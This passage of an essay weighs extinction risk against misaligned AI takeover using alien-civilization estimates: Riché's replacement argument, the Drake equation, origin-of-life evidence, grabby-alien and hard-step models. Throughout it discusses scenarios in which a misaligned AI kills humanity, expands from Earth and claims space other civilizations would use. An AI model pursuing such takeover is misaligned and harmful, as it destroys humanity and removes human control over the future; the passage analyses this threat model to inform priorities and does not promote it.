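Both projects raise the probability that an aligned civilization expands from Earth from 40% to 45%. Only the second raises the probability that an expansion is aligned if one happens, from 50% to about 56%. Riché argues that people who care about the long-term future and accept both hypotheses should try to raise this conditional probability. They would then give much lower priority to preventing nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and somewhat lower priority to AI safety work that mainly helps civilization survive long enough to expand. They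 would give higher priority to work that improves the expansion or stops a misaligned AI from expanding beyond Earth.

The effect is weaker if the hypotheses hold only in part. Riché assumes that aliens produce three quarters as much value as the average expansion from Earth. Preventing the 10 extinctions then adds 1.25 to the total, compared with 5 in an otherwise empty universe. Work against pandemics and nuclear war would lose three quarters of its long-term value, though it would still protect everyone alive today. This could matter to funders such as Open Philanthropy, which by Riché's count gave 4.0% of its 2024 grant money to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and 18.4% to risks from advanced AI.

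The choice of target would matter much less if something were almost certain to expand from Earth. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written debate hosted by Tremlett (2025), one participant put the chance that intelligent life from Earth dies out this century at much less than 1%. The participant counted AI as a survivor and reasoned that it would probably outlive most of the catastrophes it caused. If that is right, nearly all of the remaining risk is about what kind of expansion happens, and most people working on AI safety already have roughly the right target. Riché thinks extinction is more likely, partly because an AI could become able to destroy humanity before it could survive without people.

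### Another intelligent species on Earth

Humanity's replacement might also come from Earth. The planet is estimated to remain habitable for another one to two billion years, and a disease that killed only humans would leave the other primates and the rest of the biosphere. If evolution tends towards greater intelligence, as Riché considers plausible, human extinction might only delay expansion into space until the next technological species appeared. At the rate Ord calculates, a delay of 100 million years would put about 2% of the reachable galaxies out of range, and a delay of a billion years would put a little under a fifth out of range.

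This argument would work even if Earth were the only planet with life, and it does not require counting the choices of distant copies. But there is little evidence that intelligence would evolve again. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher who took part in Tremlett's symposium, finds it plausible that evolution does not repeatedly produce technological culture that builds up over generations, as it has in humans. If so, a pandemic that killed every human could end the prospect of a technological civilization on Earth, even if it left most other species unharmed. Tomasik points out that dolphins are clever but cannot write books or build cities, and that if the dinosaurs had survived, a technological species might never have appeared.

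MacAskill considers a broader catastrophe that kills humans and most other mammals, after which no technological species evolves before life on Earth dies out. He puts the chance of this happening this century at perhaps 1% to 5%. The harm from a disaster would therefore depend partly on which animals survived it.

A takeover AI would close this route, since it would have little reason to let a new species develop technology and become a rival. It might destroy the biosphere long before then by using the planet's material or blocking its sunlight. An AI that killed everyone and then broke down would leave the route open if enough complex life survived.

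### What the view implies for takeover

Aliens can settle the space humanity leaves empty, but not the space an AI from Earth already holds. In the example of 100 futures, the presence of aliens therefore raises the score of each extinction from 0 to 0.5, while each misaligned expansion still scores 0.

Tabarrok's case for gambling applies less well to advanced AI. Risking extinction is less alarming if other civilizations would fill the space, but a misaligned AI could take that space from them.

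In Tremlett's symposium, Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, asked Riché whether releasing a misaligned AI would be much the same as letting another civilization take over. Riché replied that it would not, because a typical alien civilization has some chance of aligning its own AI with good values, whereas that chance is already gone for an AI known to be misaligned. He considers releasing such an AI strongly negative.

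MacAskill distinguishes human extinction, in which the human lineage ends, from total extinction, in which no intelligent life from Earth survives. An AI that killed everyone and expanded would cause only the first. Under the second definition, most work on AI safety improves futures in which something from Earth survives, so an argument against prioritizing the prevention of total extinction does not count against that work. MacAskill also wrote in 2023 that people could still make a difference after alignment failed, because an AI that promotes suffering is much worse than one that promotes something worthless.

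If others claim most of the reachable universe first, a misaligned AI from Earth would get only a small part of it, about 5% on Finnveden's estimate. But an aligned civilization from Earth would get the same share, so the smaller territory reduces the gain from success and the loss from takeover in the same proportion.

### Objections

Riché recognizes that some resources would decay before a replacement arrived. He guesses that other civilizations would reach humanity's share of space up to 40 billion years after humanity would have, or possibly later. Sun-like stars burn for about 10 billion years, and somewhat smaller orange stars for about 100 billion. He gives a 50% chance that the main resource is gas, dark matter or dark energy, which would hardly decay, and a 20% chance that another species from Earth takes over after a short delay. In the remaining 30% of cases, he assumes a fifth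 of the resources disappear. The average loss is then 6%, which would lower his best estimate of the recovered share from 84% to 79%.

These are guesses, and the first is generous, since nobody knows how to run anything on dark energy. The assumed loss of a fifth is about what the orange stars would lose in 20 billion years. By then, all the Sun-like stars shining today would have burned out. If starlight is the main resource, the loss could be well above 6%. But many Sun-like stars in distant galaxies would burn out before anyone from Earth could reach them. Decay makes extinction worse but does not change the comparison between takeover and success, because a misaligned AI could arrive as early as an aligned civilization.

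John also objected that he has some control over what humans do with the future and none over what aliens do. Since he thinks the best futures are far better than middling ones, he finds the similarity hypothesis implausible. Riché answered that the hypothesis concerns the value people should expect in advance, not how much difference anyone can make. He thinks people know too little about how human or alien ancestry would affect a far-future civilization to say which would do better.

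John's point supports working on alignment, which Riché also favours, but it supports preventing extinction only if humans are likely to steer their future better than aliens steer theirs.

MacAskill raised a related objection. If everyone on Earth worked at it, they could raise or lower the expected value of their civilization's future, so it seems arbitrary to assume that aliens would match its present value rather than the higher or lower one. He preferred to ask whether humanity's prospects are better or worse than those of a randomly chosen civilization. Riché replied that the choice hardly matters while the possible values differ by less than about 1%. He conceded that it could matter for people who are much more certain about the effects of their actions, such as those choosing the values of the first superintelligence.

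That reply fits badly with Riché's case for alignment work, which assumes that such work can substantially change the value of an expansion. In the example of 100 futures, aligning five of the 40 misaligned AIs raises the average value of an expansion from Earth by 12.5%. Riché could answer that alien civilizations will also work on alignment and raise their average by about as much. The hypothesis would then survive this objection, unless there were good reason to think that humanity would try harder or be more successful than most.

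MacAskill was nevertheless sympathetic, though he had not yet read Riché's posts. He said the possibility of aliens had for some time been one of his reasons to favour improving the future over preventing total extinction. He thought this possibility would reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most. Riché agreed, but said the reduction could be larger if the universe has more civilizations than his best estimate, for example because intelligent life can arise around long-lived red dwarf stars, or if another species would soon replace humans on Earth.

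A factor of ten might not decide priorities by itself. Apart from the question of aliens, MacAskill also expects work on making the best use of resources outside the solar system to remain far more neglected than work on preventing catastrophe, because hardly anyone would pay for it. By contrast, at the US government's usual figure of about $10 million per life, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Other participants doubted that a figure meant for small risks could be extended this far.

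The evidence for Riché's hypotheses is preliminary. He studied each hypothesis for about a hundred hours, then published the series on discussion forums to introduce a project for which he was seeking funding. His main saturation figure comes from measuring areas on a graph in another study. He calls his similarity estimate speculative, and its 80% range runs from a quarter of the value humanity would create to twice that value. Readers can substitute their own figures without changing the logic, but the figures determine whether the effect is large enough to change what people should work on.

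In a reply to MacAskill that Riché quotes, Ord accepts that alien civilizations could change the argument and that some of the possibilities are worth analysing, but he thinks humanity is more likely to be alone in the part of the universe it could ever affect.

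## The view that no one else is within reach

If humanity is alone in the part of the universe it could ever affect, as Ord suspects, a misaligned AI would have no alien civilizations to kill, preempt or crowd out. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that current science leaves a substantial chance, though not a certainty, that the universe is empty apart from us, and that we should therefore not be surprised to see no sign of aliens.

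### The Drake equation

The astronomer Frank Drake proposed a formula for N, the number of civilizations in the Milky Way that others could detect at any one time:

N = R\* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

The table gives the range that Sandberg and colleagues use for each factor. For every factor except fl, they treat each power of ten within the range as equally likely.

| Factor | Meaning | Range |
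|---|---|---|
| R\* | Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| fp | Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| ne | Habitable planets per system with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| fl | Fraction of those planets where life begins | At most 1, with almost no lower limit |
| fi | Fraction of those where intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 |
| fc | Fraction of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years a civilization stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

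Most people who use the equation choose one best guess for each factor and multiply. Sandberg and colleagues use an invented case to show how badly this can mislead. The chance of a civilization at each star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each factor gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the probability that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if the factors are drawn at random from their ranges, 21% of galaxies are empty. The average is still 100 because a few crowded galaxies offset the empty ones.

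The gap widens when the uncertainty covers many powers of ten. Suppose a galaxy has a billion suitable planets, and the chance that a planet produces a civilization is equally likely to be any of five values.

| Chance per planet | Expected civilizations | Probability of none |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | About 0% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.00001 | About 100% |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | About 100% |
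| 10⁻²² | 10⁻¹³ | About 100% |

The average number of civilizations is 200, yet there is a 78% chance that the galaxy is empty. The average is the wrong number to use in the accounting of takeover and extinction because the displaced share q cannot exceed 1, however many civilizations there are. A small chance of a very crowded universe therefore cannot make up for a large chance of an empty one.

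### How often life begins

Sandberg and colleagues first estimate the uncertainty in N from other people's published guesses, which run from 0.0003 to 100 million. They repeatedly pick a published value for each factor at random and multiply these values together, which gives an average N of 53 million. But N is below 1 in 30% of cases, which they treat as the probability that humanity is alone in the galaxy. In 10% of cases N is below 10⁻¹⁰, which would make humanity alone in the observable universe.

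They then replace the published guesses with their own ranges. For fl they use the formula 1 − e^(−λVt), where λ is the rate at which life begins per unit volume of suitable chemicals, V is the volume of those chemicals on a planet, and t is the time available. They think t is uncertain by about three orders of magnitude and V by at least 20, since life might need a thin film of unusually concentrated material. The uncertainty about λ is far larger. If life required a long molecule to assemble by chance, the waiting time would grow exponentially with the molecule's length, which is unknown.

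"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" allows 200 orders of magnitude of uncertainty in λVt, the expected number of times life begins on a habitable planet. It uses a bell curve in powers of ten, centred on one origin per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The average N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, is now 27 million, but the median is 0.32. The probability that we are alone rises to 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe.

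The result depends mostly on the width of that curve. With every other factor at the most optimistic value in the literature, the probability of being alone in the observable universe is still 32%. A rough recalculation that narrows the curve's standard deviation from 50 to 20 gives about 25%, while 10 gives about 10% and 5 gives about 1%. By contrast, making life ten times as common throughout lowers the probability by less than a percentage point.

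For the same reason, the 38% also applies fairly well to the question of who could use the space. Counting only the reachable universe raises the probability of being alone by about one percentage point. N also includes only civilizations detectable at one time, but an expanding civilization matters whenever it arises. Counting every civilization that arises over 10 billion years, and dropping L, lowers the probability by about three percentage points.

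These figures do not include the Fermi observation. Finding nothing around 1,000 nearby stars barely changes them. A survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilization used more than 85% of the starlight. If there is a 50% chance that such civilizations are possible, and 1% of civilizations would become one, the survey raises the probability that we are alone to 66% for the galaxy and 54% for the observable universe. If civilizations would normally have settled the Milky Way by now, those probabilities are 99.6% and 85%. This last result is strong evidence against expanding civilizations, which could compete with an AI for space, but much weaker evidence against quiet ones that an AI might find at home.

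Our failure to detect alien civilizations lowers the median estimate of fl, the fraction of habitable planets on which life arises, by a factor of up to 10³⁷. It lowers the median estimate of L, the length of time a civilization remains detectable, by a factor of only about two. It is therefore much better evidence that life is rare than that civilizations soon destroy themselves.

### Evidence on the origin of life

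Life's early start on Earth may be only weak evidence that life begins easily. Earth had oceans about 4.4 billion years ago, and a 2024 study dates the last common ancestor of all living things to about 4.2 billion years ago. But if intelligence usually takes around 4 billion years to evolve, and a planet like Earth supports life for only 5 or 6 billion, observers will find that life on their planet started early even if life almost never begins.

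*Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) tries to allow for this selection effect. Kipping compares the hypothesis that life begins quickly, relative to Earth's habitable lifetime, with the hypothesis that it begins slowly. On his main assumptions, the odds in favour of a quick start are at least T/2t, where T is that lifetime and t is the time from the first oceans to the first evidence of life. With T at 5.3 billion years, fossils from 3.7 billion years ago give odds of 3.8 to 1, and chemical traces from 4.1 billion years ago give 8.7 to 1. The new date for the common ancestor gives 13 to 1, above the conventional threshold of 10 for strong evidence. Kipping warns that this date may prove wrong and that conditions like Earth's may be rare.

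Half of the probability in Sandberg and colleagues' curve lies below one origin of life per planet. Dividing the weight of that half by 13 would cut the probability that we are alone in the observable universe from 38% to about 5%, before accounting for the absence of any observed sign of aliens. Dividing by 3.8, for odds of 3.8 to 1, would cut it to 16%. These figures assume that the habitable planets in the Drake equation are enough like Earth for the comparison to apply.

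Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, find that life's early start on Earth is only weak evidence that life is common, so life could still be very rare. If a planet has observers after 4.5 billion years, life must have begun there by then, however low the usual rate. By their formula, a start after half a billion years is only about three times as likely at the best-fitting rate, two origins per billion years, as at an extremely low rate. The ratio rises to about seven if the calculation also includes when we arrived within a 10-billion-year habitable window.

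The factor, whether 3 or 13, applies almost equally to every very low rate. The timing can favour common life over rare life, but it cannot distinguish life on one planet in 10²⁰ from life on one in 10⁵⁰. Someone who was nearly certain that life was rare would still think it rare. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) likewise treats the timing as a selection effect that leaves estimates of the rate mostly dependent on prior assumptions.

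Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, uses a different argument to estimate a probability above 91% that life begins quickly on planets like Earth. The time chemistry needs to produce life and the time a planet stays habitable depend on different physics, so he expects one to be far longer than the other. He gives Earth nearly a 100% chance of life if the chemistry needs much less time than the planet stays habitable, and less than 10% if it needs much more. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, the existence of life on Earth makes a quick start more than 10 times as likely as a slow one. This works only if our own existence can count as evidence, which is disputed.

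Chemistry might eventually tell us more about how likely life is to begin than the timing of its origin on Earth can. In *The unreasonable likelihood of being*, Endres (2025) estimates that describing a primitive cell takes about a billion bits of information. To assemble one in 500 million years, chemistry would have to accumulate about two bits a year. He estimates that a small pool of organic molecules could supply about 100 bits a second if none of them went to waste. Chemistry would then need to keep only about a billionth of the supply, but nobody knows how much it would keep. Endres stresses how hard the assembly looks, but his estimate leaves the likelihood of life beginning about as uncertain as before.

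A laboratory result bears more directly on the low end of the range. RNA can both store genetic information and speed up reactions, so many researchers think it came before DNA and proteins. But the RNA molecules known to copy other RNA were so large that they seemed unlikely to form by chance. Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, found one only 45 units long in a pool of random sequences. There are about 10²⁷ possible sequences of that length, and one copy of each would weigh roughly 30 tons. A molecule of 200 units has about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences, and no planet could produce more than a tiny fraction of them. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Bridging the gap from chemistry to life* concludes that such molecules are probably much more abundant than previously thought.

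The molecule does not yet replicate by itself. According to ScienceAlert, it makes its mirror-image strand in one reaction and copies itself from that strand in another. The researchers also supplied ready-made pieces three units long. At 94.1% accuracy per unit, only about one mirror-image strand in 15 would be error-free. The discovery makes one step look less improbable, but it does not show how often the whole sequence from chemistry to cells would occur.

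Even proof that microbes are common would leave the later factors uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues assume that fi, the fraction of life-bearing planets that develop intelligence, is at least one in a thousand, but complex cells or intelligence could be far rarer. If life begins easily and expanding civilizations are still absent, a very low fi is one obvious explanation.

### Criticisms of the method

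Critics object that multiplying so many uncertain fractions favours an empty universe. A fraction cannot exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small, so greater uncertainty mostly adds very low values to the range of estimates. Defenders reply that this is why the Fermi paradox dissolves, since a silent sky is puzzling only if every factor has a known lower limit, and nobody has found one for fl, the fraction of suitable planets on which life arises.

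The reply is sound, but it does not justify a particular width for the curve. Sandberg and colleagues also count possible alternative genetic systems as a source of uncertainty. Extra routes to life can only make it more common, so they should make the lowest values of fl less likely, not more.

The most serious criticism concerns the width itself, which rests partly on an analogy with proteins. Proteins would take far longer than the age of the universe to fold if they tried shapes at random. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected sequences that do, and early chemistry may also have had unknown shortcuts. If fl lies between 0.01 and 1, N cannot fall below about one in ten million. The observable universe has many billions of galaxies, so other civilizations would then almost certainly exist.

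A floor that high needs support. Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis argued in 2002 that life's early start on Earth was strong evidence that life is common. Brewer's *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) traces much of their result to an assumption that every probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. Before any evidence, this assumption gives only a 0.1% chance that life begins on fewer than one planet in a thousand. Spreading belief evenly over powers of ten instead leaves very low rates plausible.

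One critic checked six of the lowest values for fl and fi in the survey of published guesses and reports that four do not match their sources. This undermines the 10% figure more than the 38% figure, which depends mainly on the curve for λVt.

Another objection is that the factors may not be independent. *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (2015) compares three independent factors with an extreme case in which all three are equal. Sandberg and colleagues accept that strong correlations can change what the silence implies about humanity's future. They tested two possible causes of correlation, life spreading between planets and bursts of radiation that sterilize many planets at once, and found modest effects.

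The equation also leaves out habitable moons, but even a hundredfold increase in suitable places would lower the 38% by less than two percentage points. Life spreading between stars could matter more, because life that began once might then seed a whole galaxy. Kipping calculates that an interstellar object hits Earth about once every 200 million years, so nearly all such objects would have to carry life to explain why life began so early on Earth.

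One alternative set of inputs gives a 6% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and almost no chance that it is alone in the universe. Civilizations could still be too sparse for radio searches to find, so the paradox might dissolve under these inputs too. But the implications for an AI takeover would be the opposite, because with civilizations in most galaxies, others could claim nearly everything humanity left behind if even a modest share of them expanded.

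### What an empty universe implies for takeover

If no one else is within reach, q is close to zero and s is the whole reachable universe. Extinction is then worth sqa, which is almost nothing, and so is takeover by an AI whose use of space has no value. Either outcome loses sv, the full value of success. Stopping that AI from expanding would gain nothing unless another intelligent species later evolved on Earth and settled the galaxies. Takeover would be better than extinction if the AI did anything worthwhile with the galaxies, and worse if it filled them with suffering.

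People who are unsure whether anyone else is out there should give extra weight to the possibility that no one is, because Earth has more to lose in that case. Suppose there is a 38% chance that humanity is alone. Otherwise, as in Finnveden's simulation, others take 95% of the reachable universe first and would eventually claim 70% of the rest if nothing came from Earth. Suppose also that space is worth 1 if humanity succeeds (v), 0.5 if aliens hold it (a) and 0 if misaligned AI does (u). Success is then worth 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.05, or about 0.41 of a reachable universe, and an AI takeover loses all of it. Extinction loses about 0.40, because aliens would recover only 0.01 on average. On these numbers, extinction is about 97% as bad as takeover, even with a 62% chance that others exist.

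## How many expanding civilizations there are, and when they meet

The Drake equation starts from planets and chemistry, and its least certain factor is uncertain enough to allow either an empty universe or a crowded one. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, instead estimate how far apart expanding civilizations are from when humanity appeared and the fact that it sees no alien civilizations. They conclude that expanding civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and that one starting from Earth would meet another in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If they are right, a misaligned AI from Earth would fill only a small part of the reachable universe before it reached another civilization's territory.

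The economist Robin Hanson and his co-authors call these civilizations "grabby". A grabby civilization spreads in every direction at a constant speed, visibly changes the space it occupies, and keeps that space unless another grabby civilization takes it. No new grabby civilization can start inside its territory. An AI that took over Earth and expanded would count as one. Their model has three parameters: how steeply the birth rate of grabby civilizations rises over time, how high that rate is overall, and how fast the civilizations expand.

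### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that intelligent life depends on a few hard steps. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as one that is unlikely to happen in the time available. Popular candidates include the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. On most planets, time runs out before even the first hard step happens.

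Suppose a planet stays habitable for 5 billion years, and a certain step takes a trillion years on average. The chance that it happens in time is about 1 in 200. If intelligence requires two such steps, the chance of both is 1 in 40,000. But they must also happen in the right order, which halves the chance to 1 in 80,000. For n hard steps with average waiting times a₁ to aₙ, the chance of completing them all within a time T is about

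Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

where n! is the number of possible orders. Only T depends on how long the planet lasts, so the chance grows as Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for ten times as long has ten times the chance at each step, and therefore a million times the chance of producing a civilization. The rule breaks down only when the habitable period approaches the waiting times themselves, since a chance cannot exceed 1. Cancer follows the same mathematics. A human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous, and the ages at which cancers appear fit a power law.

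Earth's history gives a rough estimate of n. On the rare planets where every hard step happens in time, the steps are evenly spaced on average, however much they differ in difficulty, and the time left after the last one is about as long as each gap. Hanson and colleagues take Earth's habitable period to be about 5.4 billion years, so each gap should average 5.4/(n + 1) billion years. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests 12 or 13 steps. About 1.1 billion years remain for complex life, which suggests 4. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle estimate and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible. These estimates rest on only two gaps, either of which could easily be far from the average.

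### Why humanity looks early

About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun. The smallest stars, red dwarfs, can last up to 20 trillion years. If their planets stay habitable for most of that time, then by the power law, nearly all civilizations should arise on those planets in the distant future. Yet humanity appeared only 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang.

Hanson and colleagues calculate what share of all civilizations should have appeared by now if none prevented others from appearing. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, the share is below 1% for any number of hard steps from two up. With six hard steps, it is below 11% even if no planet lasts longer than 10 billion years. Assuming that small stars are less suitable for life does not explain why humanity appeared so early, unless they are almost completely excluded.

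Their own solution is that if grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, a new civilization can arise in empty space only before they arrive. A red dwarf's planets may have trillions of habitable years ahead, but a grabby civilization will occupy them long before most of those years have passed. Anyone who sees an empty sky must therefore live early. This argument holds for any kind of life, whereas attempts to rule out red dwarfs usually assume that life needs conditions like Earth's.

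The argument treats humanity as a random draw from a large group of civilizations, which is a contested way to reason. A smaller problem is that it doesn't explain why we orbit a star as young as the Sun. If planets can last more than 20 billion years and there are more than about four hard steps, fewer than 10% of the civilizations that have appeared so far should orbit stars that young, because older stars have had more time. Hanson and colleagues suggest that there were fewer hard steps, or that life began near an older star and later spread to Earth.

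### From three parameters to a map

Hanson and colleagues estimate the overall birth rate of grabby civilizations by assuming that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, and that our position in space and time is typical of where and when such civilizations start. Today's date is then roughly a random draw from their starting dates. The method works even if humanity never expands, just as someone on a strange planet could estimate its gravity from how high they think they could jump, without jumping.

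Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half of light speed, because we see none in the sky. If they expanded slowly, their light would arrive long before they did, and most new civilizations would see altered regions much larger than the full Moon. Speeds below about a third of light speed therefore fit the empty sky badly. If they expand fast, almost any civilization near enough to see would already be here, and humanity would never have evolved.

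The simulation scatters 100 million possible starting points at random through space, with dates that follow the power law. It then deletes every point that an earlier civilization would have reached. The remaining points are where and when civilizations start. Halving the expansion speed halves the distances between civilizations and leaves the pattern otherwise unchanged, so each civilization gets an eighth as much volume.

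The table gives results for two combinations of power and speed. Each range covers the middle half of civilizations.

| | n = 6, half of light speed | n = 12, three quarters of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting date, billion years after the Big Bang | 15.3 to 21.2 | 13.5 to 16.0 |
| Time until first meeting, billion years | 0.5 to 2.2 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| Share of the universe still empty at the start | 32% to 83% | 29% to 81% |

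In the slower case, at least three quarters of civilizations can see another when they start, so our empty sky would be somewhat unusual. It would be less surprising in the faster case. With a higher exponent, civilizations start within a shorter period just before space runs out, so they are closer together and each gets fewer galaxies. Over the range that Hanson and colleagues consider plausible, each gets between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

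*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) finds this picture in tension with the cosmological principle, which holds that the universe is much the same everywhere on large scales. The tension seems mild, because in the model expanding civilizations are equally likely to arise anywhere, and humanity is in a region that none of them has reached yet.

### Olson's models

The physicist S. Jay Olson had earlier developed similar models without hard steps. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (Olson 2018) assumes that intelligent life appears only on Earth-like planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old, which excludes the long-lived planets that give rise to the earliness puzzle. If nobody expanded, the average civilization would appear 14.9 to 17.1 billion years after the Big Bang, depending on how often gamma-ray bursts and similar disasters set life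 back. Humanity would be slightly early, but not early enough to need a special explanation.

Expansion still affects who can appear. In Olson's model, the fraction of the universe that remains unoccupied at time t is

g(t) = exp(−∫ f(t′) V(t′, t) dt′)

where f(t′) is the rate at which expanding civilizations start at an earlier time t′, and V(t′, t) is the volume that each of them fills by time t. The more often they start, the sooner space runs out and the later humanity looks compared with everyone else who finds an empty galaxy to evolve in. Olson therefore chooses how late humanity is and works out the birth rate that would make it so.

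He does this for 81 scenarios. The next table shows the average number of expanding civilizations that should be visible from Earth when gamma-ray bursts follow their observed history.

| Expansion speed | Humanity at the average date | One standard deviation late | Two standard deviations late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 57 | 520 | 1,800 |
| 50% of light speed | 0.40 | 3.7 | 13 |
| 90% of light speed | 0.021 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

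If expansion at 90% of light speed is practical, the sky would probably look empty even if much of the universe were already occupied. Any civilizations expanding more slowly should be conspicuous. Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, calculates that the nearest visible one would typically cover around 1% of the sky, about 2,000 times the area of the full Moon, and be on the order of a billion light years away. The review *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) repeats this distance.

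Olson and Hanson agree that expanding civilizations could be extremely rare per galaxy and still fill the universe, but they disagree about how many there are in a given volume. In Olson's typical scenario, one civilization starts expanding every billion years in a sphere with a radius of 5 billion light years, or about ten over ten billion years. By Hanson and colleagues' count, that sphere contains about a billion galaxies, so it would eventually hold between 35 and 10,000 grabby civilizations. Much of the difference comes from the power law in Hanson's model, which makes the birth rate climb so steeply that many civilizations start before any has expanded far. The birth rate changes slowly in Olson's model, so the first few civilizations have time to fill most of the space.

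### Whether hard steps are real

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may have been no hard steps. The main evidence that a step was improbable is that it seems to have happened only once, but a likely step could also look unique. Other lineages may have taken it and died out, or the first to take it may have filled the niche and kept later ones out. The step may also have changed the planet so much that it could not happen again. Photosynthesis, for example, added oxygen to the air, which destroyed the conditions in which life began.

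The amoeba *Paulinella* shows how easily evidence of a repeated evolutionary step could vanish. Its ancestors acquired photosynthetic structures from bacteria around 100 million years ago, roughly a billion years or more after the ancestors of algae and plants did the same. Biologists know of only three species of these photosynthetic amoebae. If they had lived and died out in the distant past, biologists today could not tell that this step had happened twice.

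Mills and colleagues attribute humanity's late arrival to slow changes in Earth's surface. Humans need air with more than half of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere reached that point permanently only about 400 million years ago. If so, humans appeared fairly soon after Earth became habitable for them, and other planets with a similar history should often produce something comparable. They present this explanation as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not as a disproof of it.

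Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that any single step might have waited for oxygen or some other condition, but that this does not explain why the major steps are roughly evenly spaced, with gaps about as long as the time Earth has left. Hard steps would explain both facts, which otherwise look like a coincidence. And if civilizations arise easily, something else must explain why none of them has visibly spread across the sky.

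The argument from even spacing is weaker than it looks, because some researchers have used spacing to decide which events count as hard steps, and a list made that way will be evenly spaced. A bigger problem for Mills and colleagues is that we see no sign of alien civilizations. If technological civilizations are common, nearly all must fail to expand, and whatever stops them would probably stop an AI from Earth too.

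Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, keeps the hard steps but adds the long delays that followed them. For example, more than a billion years passed between the first complex cells and the first large animals. These delays leave less of Earth's history to divide among hard steps, so Watson's estimate of n, the number of hard steps, falls to two or three.

With n = 2, a planet that lasts ten times as long has only 100 times the chance of producing a civilization. Humanity still looks very early if some planets stay habitable for trillions of years. But if planets stay habitable for at most 20 billion years, up to about 12% of civilizations could have appeared by now, so humanity's early appearance would be only a mild coincidence. With a lower n, civilizations would also appear over a longer period, so each would claim more space before meeting its neighbours.

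Telescopes that analyse the air of distant planets could help decide between these accounts. Watson expects some planets to have an atmosphere like early Earth's, before oxygen built up, but thinks astronomers will probably not find any like today's. Mills and colleagues expect both kinds to be common, with oxygen on the older planets.

### Planets of red dwarfs

The earliness argument is much stronger if planets around red dwarfs can support civilizations. These stars are so dim that a planet must orbit very close to have liquid water. One side of the planet may then face the star permanently, and flares or the early loss of its atmosphere could prevent complex life. Researchers disagree about how serious these problems are. Hanson and colleagues point out that most would hardly matter on a planet covered by ocean.

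Even if red dwarfs are suitable, the deadline explains only why humanity appeared when it did, not why we orbit a star like the Sun. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites an estimate that red dwarfs have about 50 times as many rocky planets as stars broadly like the Sun. A red dwarf's long life gives its planets little advantage before the deadline, since no planet can be older than the universe. But if these planets were as suitable as Earth, they would be so numerous that only about one civilization in 50 would orbit a star like ours. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) similarly notes that if intelligence requires hard steps, we should not expect to orbit a yellow star unless planets with one side always facing their star are uninhabitable.

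If humanity's early arrival needs explaining, then so does its unusual star. The simplest explanation for the star is that red dwarfs rarely host civilizations, which would also remove most of the puzzle about timing. A milder puzzle would remain if orange dwarfs, which last somewhat longer than the Sun, can host them. When the Center on Long-Term Risk assumed that humanity is typical but allowed for doubt about whether long-lived planets can support advanced life, it concluded with about 85% confidence that there are no grabby civilizations in our future. The conclusion reversed when it assumed that they can.

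### Whether everyone expands at the same speed

Both models assume that every civilization expands at the same speed. Olson reasons that advanced civilizations would all reach the same technological limits, and Hanson and colleagues add that competition would favour the fastest. But Olson acknowledges that a mix of rare fast expanders and common slow ones could change his results substantially. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) also uses a model with only three parameters, and argues that every extra assumption would give critics another point to attack. That is a good reason to start with a simple model, but it is not evidence that civilizations are alike.

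The empty sky limits the number of slow expanders much more than the number of fast ones. It would not limit either number if the expanders' territory looked natural, and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) raises the possibility that the territory of expanding machines may look that way. Hanson and colleagues accept that expansion could be slower in that case, and suggest that astronomers look for faint circular borders.

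Speed also affects where borders fall. Suppose two civilizations a billion light years apart start at the same time, and ignore the expansion of space. If one travels at 80% of light speed and the other at 50%, the faster one gets about 62% of the distance. A head start can matter just as much, since if both travel at 50% of light speed but one leaves 500 million years earlier, the earlier one gets 62.5%. An AI from Earth with faster probes than its neighbours could therefore make up for a fairly late start.

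### How much space an AI from Earth would hold
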